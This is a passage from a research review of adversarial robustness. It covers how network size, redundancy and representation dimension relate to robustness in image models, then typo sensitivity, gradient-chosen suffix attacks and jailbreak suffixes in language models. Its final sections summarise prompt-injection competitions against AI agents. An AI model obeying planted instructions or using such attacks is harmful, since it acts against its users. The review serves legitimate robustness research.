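The two WideResNets have about 37 million and 267 million parameters. The larger one scored 3.5 points higher with 1 million synthetic images and 2.7 points higher with 100 million. Huang and colleagues, who used only the original images, had gained almost nothing between 38 and 68 million parameters. Extra images therefore seem to make larger networks more useful, but the table does not show the benefit of size growing as the synthetic data increase from 1 million to 100 million images. The benefit can also be small, as when a 106-layer version trained with 1 million synthetic images scored only 0.4 points higher than the 70-layer one.

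Data can matter more than any of these changes in size. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Its robust accuracy against projected gradient descent attacks was 56.9% when it was trained on the original images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

Their experiments also allow a comparison at nearly equal compute. The larger of their two networks took 3.25 times as long per training step, so training it for 2,000 passes cost about as much as training the smaller one for 6,000:

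| Network | Passes | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 75.0% |

Training the smaller network for longer was at least as good a use of the extra compute as training a larger one, which agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' result. The larger network then gained 2.8 points from five times as much training. The smaller one might have gained as much, but Wu, Song and colleagues did not train it for 10,000 passes.

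Few of these studies adjusted the strength of regularization to the size of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with a weight of 5 for every network, from 6 to 316 million parameters. If Wu and colleagues' finding carries over to large synthetic datasets, the biggest networks had too little regularization, and the scaling law underestimates how much size can help. The best weight also depends on the network's design and the training data. It was 3 for the smaller vision transformer and 5 for WideResNets trained with synthetic images.

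## Whether robust networks spread or concentrate their representations

The four views imply different internal structures for a robust network. If redundancy dilutes a perturbation, many units in a robust network should carry the same evidence. If pooling or crowding makes networks fragile, a robust one should use fewer features or keep them further apart. Researchers have measured redundancy and dimension in trained networks, and some have deliberately changed them. Adversarially trained networks are usually more redundant than ordinary ones. The evidence on dimension is mixed, partly because the word refers to different quantities in different studies.

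### What the measures count

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at every position in the image. Two feature maps are near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is close to 1. A cruder measure counts active units, which are those with a nonzero output on at least one test image.

Measures of dimension usually start from the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how the units' outputs vary together over a set of images. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions called principal components. The participation ratio condenses them into one number:

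(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), for example, uses this ratio to measure the effective dimensionality of a network's responses to images. If a layer has 100 eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 100²/100 = 100. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 99 are 1, the ratio is 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9.

Many studies instead count the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. That count is 99 for both spectra, because the small eigenvalues in the uneven spectrum add up to about half of its variance. The same layer can therefore have four dimensions or 99, depending on the measure.

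The decay exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, assuming the nth is proportional to 1/n^α. If a layer of 1,000 units followed this rule exactly, its participation ratio would be 510 for α = 0.5, 34 for α = 1, 2.5 for α = 2 and 1.4 for α = 3. Researchers fit the exponent to only part of the spectrum, so a large fitted exponent does not necessarily mean a ratio this low.

### Redundant units in robust networks

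Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, grouped feature maps whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 and counted a map as redundant if it shared a group with another. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets had more redundant maps, most clearly in the networks with the most capacity. Among ordinarily trained networks, wide ones had more redundant maps than narrow ones.

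Some of this redundancy may come from how it was measured. The robust networks also had more maps that were active almost everywhere on every image, and the cosine does not subtract a map's average value. Two maps that vary independently around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96, so they count as near-duplicates.

Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues shows that redundant features are not enough for robustness. They took adversarially trained networks and retrained only the last layer on clean images, which left the feature maps, and so their redundancy, unchanged. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the same budget, robust accuracy fell less, from 38.9% to 34.5%. How the last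 layer combines the features evidently affects robustness, but much more in the first network than in the second.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured redundancy in the layer just before the class scores of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 units and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-10 images. It came within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole layer. Different random choices gave nearly the same result, so the useful information was spread throughout the layer.

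An adversarially trained ResNet-50 could lose even more units. Nanda and colleagues compared subsets of a layer's units with the full layer, using a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two arrange the same images. A random tenth of the robust network's units scored above 0.9. Training against L2 attacks produced more of this redundancy than training against L-infinity attacks.

The link between redundancy and robustness is only a correlation, because Nanda and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy or change a network's redundancy to see whether its robustness changed. Other factors also affected redundancy. Vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more redundant, and a ResNet-50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer had almost no redundancy. Dropout had almost no effect at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, although it might be expected to increase redundancy.

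### Many copies of a few features

High redundancy and low dimension can occur together. Consider three ways to use a layer of 1,000 units, with every active unit varying by the same amount and every feature independent of the others:

| What the units carry | Active units | Units with a duplicate | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, one unit each | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 features, 100 units each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
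| 10 features, one unit each, the rest silent | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The layer with 100 copies of each feature has as many active units as the layer with 1,000 features, but the same participation ratio as the layer with ten working units. It is spread out by the first measure and concentrated by the second, so a study that finds more redundancy in robust networks does not contradict one that finds fewer dimensions.

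Nanda and colleagues found signs of this arrangement in real networks. A classifier trained on k randomly chosen units did about as well as one trained on the first k principal components, as long as k was more than about a fifth of the units. The random units would have done much worse if each unit encoded something different and only a few encoded what the task required.

However, copies with aligned gradients do not dilute a perturbation, so on the dilution view, near-duplicate feature maps should bring little benefit. If adversarial training produces them, they are more likely a by-product of relying on fewer features than the source of the robustness.

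### Dimension after adversarial training

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of dimensions. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, counted the principal components that explained 99% of the variance in the 512 features of a ResNet-18. They compared ordinary training, two standard forms of adversarial training and a method of their own. Their method trains a second network to tell the features of clean images from those of attacked images, while the main network learns to make the two indistinguishable. The CIFAR-10 results, with attacks at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, were:

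| Training | Principal components | Accuracy under projected gradient descent | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 75 | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 70 | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitization | 12 | 59.4% | 37.3% |

The standard methods raised robust accuracy from zero to between 36% and 44%, while the number of components barely changed and all 512 units stayed active. The new method left 389 units active and needed far fewer components. It was the most robust method under projected gradient descent, but its accuracy was 22 points lower under AutoAttack, which put it behind TRADES. Its low dimension therefore coincided with features that were harder for projected gradient descent, the weaker attack, to exploit, but not with the best robustness.

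On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the number of components from 376 to 440, and TRADES lowered it to 339. The figures for the new method are less certain because Bashivan and colleagues' text and appendix disagree. The text gives 9 components for CIFAR-10 and 76 for CIFAR-100, while the appendix gives 12 and 304.

These counts could still be consistent with the greater redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found. A similarity score based on how images are arranged depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, while the 99% rule also includes many small ones. Adversarial training could make the leading components more dominant and leave a long tail of minor ones, as in the spectrum that has four dimensions by one measure and 99 by the other. Bashivan and colleagues did not report participation ratios, which would help settle this.

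The dimension of clean activations may also be a poor guide to attacks for a more basic reason. Suppose ordinary images vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one input direction and 0.01 along another. A layer passes the first direction through unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. The variances of its outputs are then 1 and 0.01, and the participation ratio is 1.02, so the layer looks one-dimensional. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move the output by 0.5 along the first direction and by 5 along the second. The direction most useful to the attacker therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variance in clean activations.

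The results may also depend on which layers are measured. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) reports that dimensionality in the early layers predicted worst-case vulnerability in a ResNet-18 trained on small ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Bashivan and colleagues looked only at the last set of features.

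### Imposing a spectrum

Comparing networks that are already trained can't show whether the spectrum affects robustness, so several researchers have added a term to the training loss that pushes the spectrum towards a chosen shape.

The idea came from neuroscientists who recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the eigenvalues fell off roughly as 1/n. They also proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d) for the response to change smoothly with the input, where d is the dimension of the set of inputs. With a flatter spectrum, tiny changes to an image could change the response abruptly. When d is large, 1/n is close to the flattest spectrum that smoothness allows.

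In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) imposed this 1/n spectrum on networks that classify MNIST digits. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, it clearly increased robustness to one-step and 40-step L-infinity attacks. It also gave the network a much higher effective dimension than ordinary training did, so the more robust network had a more spread-out representation.

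They also tested the opposite of concentration by whitening the middle layer of a fully connected network with three hidden layers, which makes all that layer's eigenvalues equal. The network became less robust, and imposing the 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not restore its robustness. Without whitening, imposing the spectrum on the last hidden layer alone had no effect on robustness, but imposing it on all the layers made the network more robust.

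Nassar and colleagues tried only one target exponent. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, varied it and found that steeper spectra were often better. Fully connected networks on MNIST were most robust at exponents of about 2 to 3. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was most robust at an exponent of around 3, although its clean accuracy was highest below 1. A convolutional network on MNIST showed no clear peak in robustness. Robustness did not change when they applied a weak penalty whose target was the exponent that ordinary training produced, which suggests that the spectrum itself made a difference.

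The two studies agree that very flat spectra are harmful. But Nassar and colleagues made ordinary networks more robust by adding dimensions, whereas Gerum and colleagues did so by removing them. The networks differed in their activation functions and use of batch normalization, and the penalties treated the leading eigenvalues differently, so the starting spectra may not have been comparable.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry less directly. They trained a network with three hidden layers one layer at a time, pushing the ratio of between-class to within-class distances towards a target slightly above 1. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the network withstood one-step attacks and random noise better than an ordinary network. Its smaller eigenvalues also fell off faster, and the variance became concentrated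 in fewer directions with each successive layer. This result agrees with that of Gerum and colleagues, but the method changed the class distances, the spectrum and the training procedure at once.

All three are interventions, so they are better evidence about causes than comparisons of finished networks. But a penalty on the spectrum changes the weights in ways that can also shrink the input gradient or enlarge the network's margins. Nassar and colleagues found that penalising the input gradient directly gave more robustness than the 1/n spectrum did, and the resulting networks did not have that spectrum, so the gradient seems to be closer to the cause.

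The attacks were also weak. Gerum and colleagues limited CIFAR-10 perturbations to 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, and Ren and colleagues relied on a single-step attack. Many of the networks used S-shaped activations, which become nearly flat for large inputs and can leave an attack with almost no gradient to follow. None of the three studies used AutoAttack to rule this out, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

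### Dimensions of the weights and of the inputs

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, report a nearly linear relation between lower effective dimensionality and greater robustness. Their measure has nothing to do with activations. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss with respect to the network's weights. With eigenvalues λᵢ and a positive constant z, the measure is

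sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1, and one much smaller adds nearly 0. If z = 1 and the eigenvalues are 10, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 2. The measure counts the directions in which changing the weights would noticeably affect the loss. A network can have few such directions and high-dimensional activations, or the reverse.

Khachaturov and Mullins defined robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. After removing outliers, they found that a reduction of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in robustness across adversarially and ordinarily trained networks. Larger networks within a family usually had lower effective dimensionality, though ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR were exceptions. They make no causal claim.

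The relation fits the link that Gamba and colleagues drew between flat losses and gentle slopes better than it fits any claim about concentrated representations. One of the training methods compared perturbs the weights to make the loss flatter. It reduced the measure by 19% to 24%, an effect close to the one it was designed to have.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They generated these images by starting from random noise and changing it until the network reached that confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the images had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks,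 those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust network's sets had a far higher dimension than the photographs.

They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the input space, so every image lies close to every class. Their calculation for an idealised ellipsoid supports the direction of this effect but not its size. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, its typical squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The unsquared distance is then still about 7, four times the longest change the 8/255 budget allows.

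The correlation also comes partly from how the images are sampled. Random noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the finished images stay almost as spread out as the noise they came from. A robust network requires larger changes, which can bring the images closer together. The measured dimension may therefore result from adversarial sensitivity. A control experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, supports this explanation. The set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the sets for real descriptions.

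### Sparse and low-rank networks

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network, and low-rank methods restrict each layer's weight matrix to a few directions. Experiments have often given conflicting results on whether such compression helps or hurts robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity reduced it.

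They propose that the harm comes from how much a layer can stretch a perturbation. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions, and the largest is the most it can stretch any L2 perturbation. Suppose the squares of a layer's singular values add up to 100. If there are 100 singular values of 1, no perturbation grows. If there are instead four nonzero singular values, each equal to 5, a perturbation along any of those four directions grows fivefold. Concentrating the weights in a few units has a similar effect under an L-infinity budget, because the largest sum of absolute weights for any one unit determines how much a perturbation can grow.

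Barsbey and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound is loose. It allows the layer with four singular values to stretch its input by a factor of 25, although no singular value could exceed 10. Their experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately made networks compressible. Compressible networks were less robust across a range of datasets and designs, and adversarial training did not remove the difference.

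The mechanism assumes that the total size of the weights stays the same. If training shrinks the weights while concentrating them, the largest singular value can fall. The danger comes from training that concentrates the weights, since deleting the small singular values of a finished layer leaves the largest one unchanged.

Sparse activations have a poor record as a defence. Stochastic activation pruning switches off units at random while a network is running and tends to spare the most active ones. Carletti and colleagues list it among the defences that failed against improved attacks. In their own measurements, adversarial training made more feature maps active, and on more images, which does not support the idea that robust networks are sparse.

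Concentrated weights also differ from concentrated activations, because activations depend on how the inputs vary as well as on the weights. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a defence that keeps each layer's singular values close to 1, which keeps the layers far from low rank. Measured by the 99% rule in a fully connected network, activations under this defence occupied more dimensions at every layer than under the alternatives. One of those alternatives also made the network more robust, but its activations occupied fewer dimensions.

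## Whether larger language models resist small changes to their input

Larger language models are sometimes harder to mislead with small changes to their input, but the benefit of size depends on the task and the model's training. These results are hard to compare with those for images because text has no equivalent of a limit on how much each pixel can change.

### What counts as a small change to text

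A language model splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with a vector from a fixed list. An attacker who edits the text can swap one token for another but can't move a token's vector slightly. The natural budget is therefore the number of characters, words or tokens that the attacker may replace or add, which resembles an L0 budget. Even a small budget leaves many options, since there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

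Changing a few tokens of text can change the correct answer, whereas small changes to an image's pixels almost never do. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding ten tokens of gibberish may leave it intact, although any reader would notice them. Researchers therefore have to check separately that the correct answer has not changed. The gradient is also less useful for text, because it is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token changes its vector by a large amount. Attacks typically use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then run the model on each. Some researchers instead alter the token vectors directly, within an L2 limit, but the altered vectors usually do not correspond to any actual text.

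Mistyping one letter can make a model's tokenizer split a familiar word into several unrelated fragments. Tao, Friedland and Kong compared random character errors with random word deletions in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026). At the same error rate, character errors altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. Part of this difference comes from the definition of the rate. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words will contain an error, whereas a 10% deletion rate affects only 10% of words.

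### Typing errors and random noise

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two families of models on French text with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard slips. In the heavier setting, they altered about 5% of words for missing apostrophes and 10% for missing accents and keyboard slips. The table gives results for 3,360 questions with fixed answer options. The last column is the increase in negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

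| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) | Increase in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0% | 1.8 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.4% | 1.3 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 80.7% | 0.7 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 75.9% | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 78.7% | 0.6 | 0.024 |

Larger models lost less accuracy in both the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, but the losses were small, and only those of the two smaller Qwen3 models were statistically significant. The models' probabilities did not become steadier with size, and in the Gemma-3 family the log-likelihood worsened more in the larger models.

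Yu and colleagues also found that errors mostly changed answers when the model's top two options were already close. Size may therefore help by widening the margin between options, without making the output less sensitive to the text. The log-likelihoods only weakly support this explanation because they also depend on the scale of each model's scores. When the researchers rescaled the scores to match each model's accuracy, going from light to heavy errors raised the figure by 0.006, 0.011 and 0.007 in the three Gemma-3 models, with no trend across model sizes.

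A larger comparison also found that size had little effect on how far the output moved. Tao and colleagues measured how much the next-token predictions of 18 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, shifted as noise in the input increased. The shifts were almost the same across models when words were deleted, with a standard deviation of 2.0% of the mean, compared with 4.8% for character errors. Differences between models accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual responses to deleted words and 4.6% for character errors. Like a gradient norm, this measure leaves out the margin, so larger models' answers could still change less often.

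Other studies of typing errors disagree about whether larger models keep their accuracy better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models were more robust. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation with size and suggests that the quality of the pretraining data matters more. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), even a model with 235 billion parameters, like smaller models, lost more accuracy when letters within Korean syllables were wrong than when spaces were missing.

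### Replacements chosen to do harm

All these errors are random, so they give little information about the worst case. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random replacements with harmful ones at the same randomly chosen positions in Wikipedia passages. To find each harmful replacement, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 candidates and kept the one that raised the model's loss the most. They then scored the difference between the text the model generated after the clean passage and after the altered one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

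With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, harmful replacements produced a difference of 0.25 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.24 in the largest, which has about 12 times as many parameters. Random replacements produced a difference of 0.18 in both. The results were nearly the same for two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, the difference across all six models ranged from 0.61 to 0.64 for harmful replacements and from 0.57 to 0.58 for random ones.

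Model size therefore made almost no difference to how sensitive the models were to either kind of change. The attack would have been stronger if it had also chosen which positions to change. The results measure sensitivity rather than error, because changing the words in a passage may change which continuation is appropriate.

### Short suffixes and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size on actual errors over a much wider range. They replaced each language model's output layer with a classifier and trained the resulting model on 20,000 examples of a task. Their main model family, Pythia, ran from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing Pythia models isolates the effect of size unusually well. The second family, Qwen2.5, had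 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

There were six classification tasks:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, adds ten tokens to the end of the input and improves them one replacement at a time. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on each example and recorded the attack success rate. In the last two tasks, the prompt instructs the model to ignore everything after the passwords or words, so a suffix cannot change the correct answer. For the other tasks, they checked this by hand on a random sample.

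Whether larger Pythia models resisted the attack better depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On word length, size gave no apparent benefit.

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy on unattacked inputs rose from 86.1% to 95.5% on film reviews and from 87.6% to 96.0% on word length. Only the film-review classifier became more robust, so better classification does not explain these differences. The attack ran for ten rounds on some tasks and two on others, so the results can be used to compare model sizes on the same task, but not to compare tasks.

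Size mattered less in the Qwen2.5 family. It seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and its effect on helpfulness was unclear. The models spanned a narrower range of sizes, and Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

Howe and colleagues found a consistent benefit from size in one further test, which measured whether a suffix could make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Each larger model was harder to attack than the one before. The researchers attribute this to the safety training that chat models receive, which the classifiers had not had. The task also differed, so this comparison alone cannot confirm their explanation.

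### Suffixes after adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the suffix attack. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They strengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training often lowers it in image networks.

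Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But each round took more computation, enough that larger models used more in total. In the image experiments, too, smaller networks often reached a given level of robustness with less computation. Large classifiers that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

The benefit of size was sometimes clearer when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues evaluated the Pythia spam classifiers with the adversarial tokens placed 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. Size offered no advantage against a different suffix attack that was weaker than the one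 used in training. After training on random suffixes, small models gained more protection against the gradient attack than large ones did.

### The balance between attack and defence

The attacker can also spend more computation. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with attack compute, and they fitted the relation

success rate/(1 − success rate) = B × (attack compute)^a

If a were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply an attack's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 10% success rate to 53%. Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because every step requires running the model. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size.

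They calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the slope on a logarithmic plot were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the training compute would only double the attack compute. The slope was even lower, and so worse for the defender, when the attack differed from the one used in training.

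On spam, however, the curves for larger models shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues argue that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if model size and adversarial training both keep increasing. Their argument extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and from one kind of defence. It also compares different kinds of spending, since the defender uses compute to train the model once, while the attacker uses it on every input.

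### Reward models of three sizes

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Reward models are a useful test case because damaging a bad answer should not make it score higher than a good one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models from the same series that, to their knowledge, had no adversarial training. They used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and edited the bad answers for up to 512 steps. The table gives the share of attacks that made a bad answer score higher than the good one, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

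| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Token swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps suggested by another language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The middle model was the most robust to all three kinds of edit. In a fourth test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted a failure whenever its score rose. The failure rate increased with size, from 0.46% to 0.56% and then 2.01%. They tested only one model of each size, so the results cannot show whether 3 billion parameters is a favourable size or that model was just unusually robust. The largest model also started from a different release of the underlying language model. The results do rule out a reliable gain in robustness with each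 increase in size.

Most of these attacks took more than a hundred edits, so the altered answers are not small perturbations in the usual sense. The number of steps is more informative than the success rate, which depends heavily on how long the search runs. Like the distance to a decision boundary, the number of steps shows how much an attacker has to change. In a separate experiment, Tamber and colleagues trained a search engine's retrieval model to resist simple edits. Attacks on this model succeeded 9% of the time with a modest search and 78% with a more thorough one. Weak attacks can therefore make text models look more robust than they are, just as they can with image models.

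### Planted instructions

Many language models work as agents that read emails, web pages and files for their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make an agent break its rules or act against the user's wishes, often by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Two public competitions have measured how often these attacks succeed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. It found only a limited correlation between robustness and model size, capability or the computation used per answer. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

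*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which drew 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with capability strongly reducing vulnerability or slightly increasing it.

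Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Only Haiku reasoned before answering, but this probably does not explain why it did worst, because reasoning was associated with slightly greater robustness in a separate test of Kimi K2. Participants could choose which models to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced a similar number of attackers and that this number did not clearly predict success rates.

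Neither competition can separate the effect of size from those of capability and training. Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not publish its models' parameter counts, so the models within the family are ordered by capability and only presumably by size. A developer may also give its most capable model more or better safety training. Training differs even more between families, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that family and training recipe matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Isolating the effect of size would require models of several sizes with identical pretraining and safety training. The Pythia comparison comes close to this for classifiers.

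Obeying a planted instruction is also a different failure from sensitivity to noise. A gibberish adversarial suffix can change the model's answer without giving a reader any reason to change it, whereas a planted instruction has a clear meaning and the model's mistake is to act on it despite its source. Making the model less sensitive to its input would not solve this, because an agent must act on the same instruction when it comes from its user. A more capable model might be better at recognising that an instruction is illegitimate, but also better at carrying it out.

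Robustness to edits does not reliably carry over to inserted text, even when that text contains no instructions. Tamber and colleagues trained a search-ranking model to resist simple character and word edits, which reduced the success rate of those edits from 94.2% to 75.6%. But inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 23.0% of cases, up slightly from 21.1% before the training. Training against inserted sentences reduced those cases to 0.2%, but simple edits succeeded 96.2% of the time.
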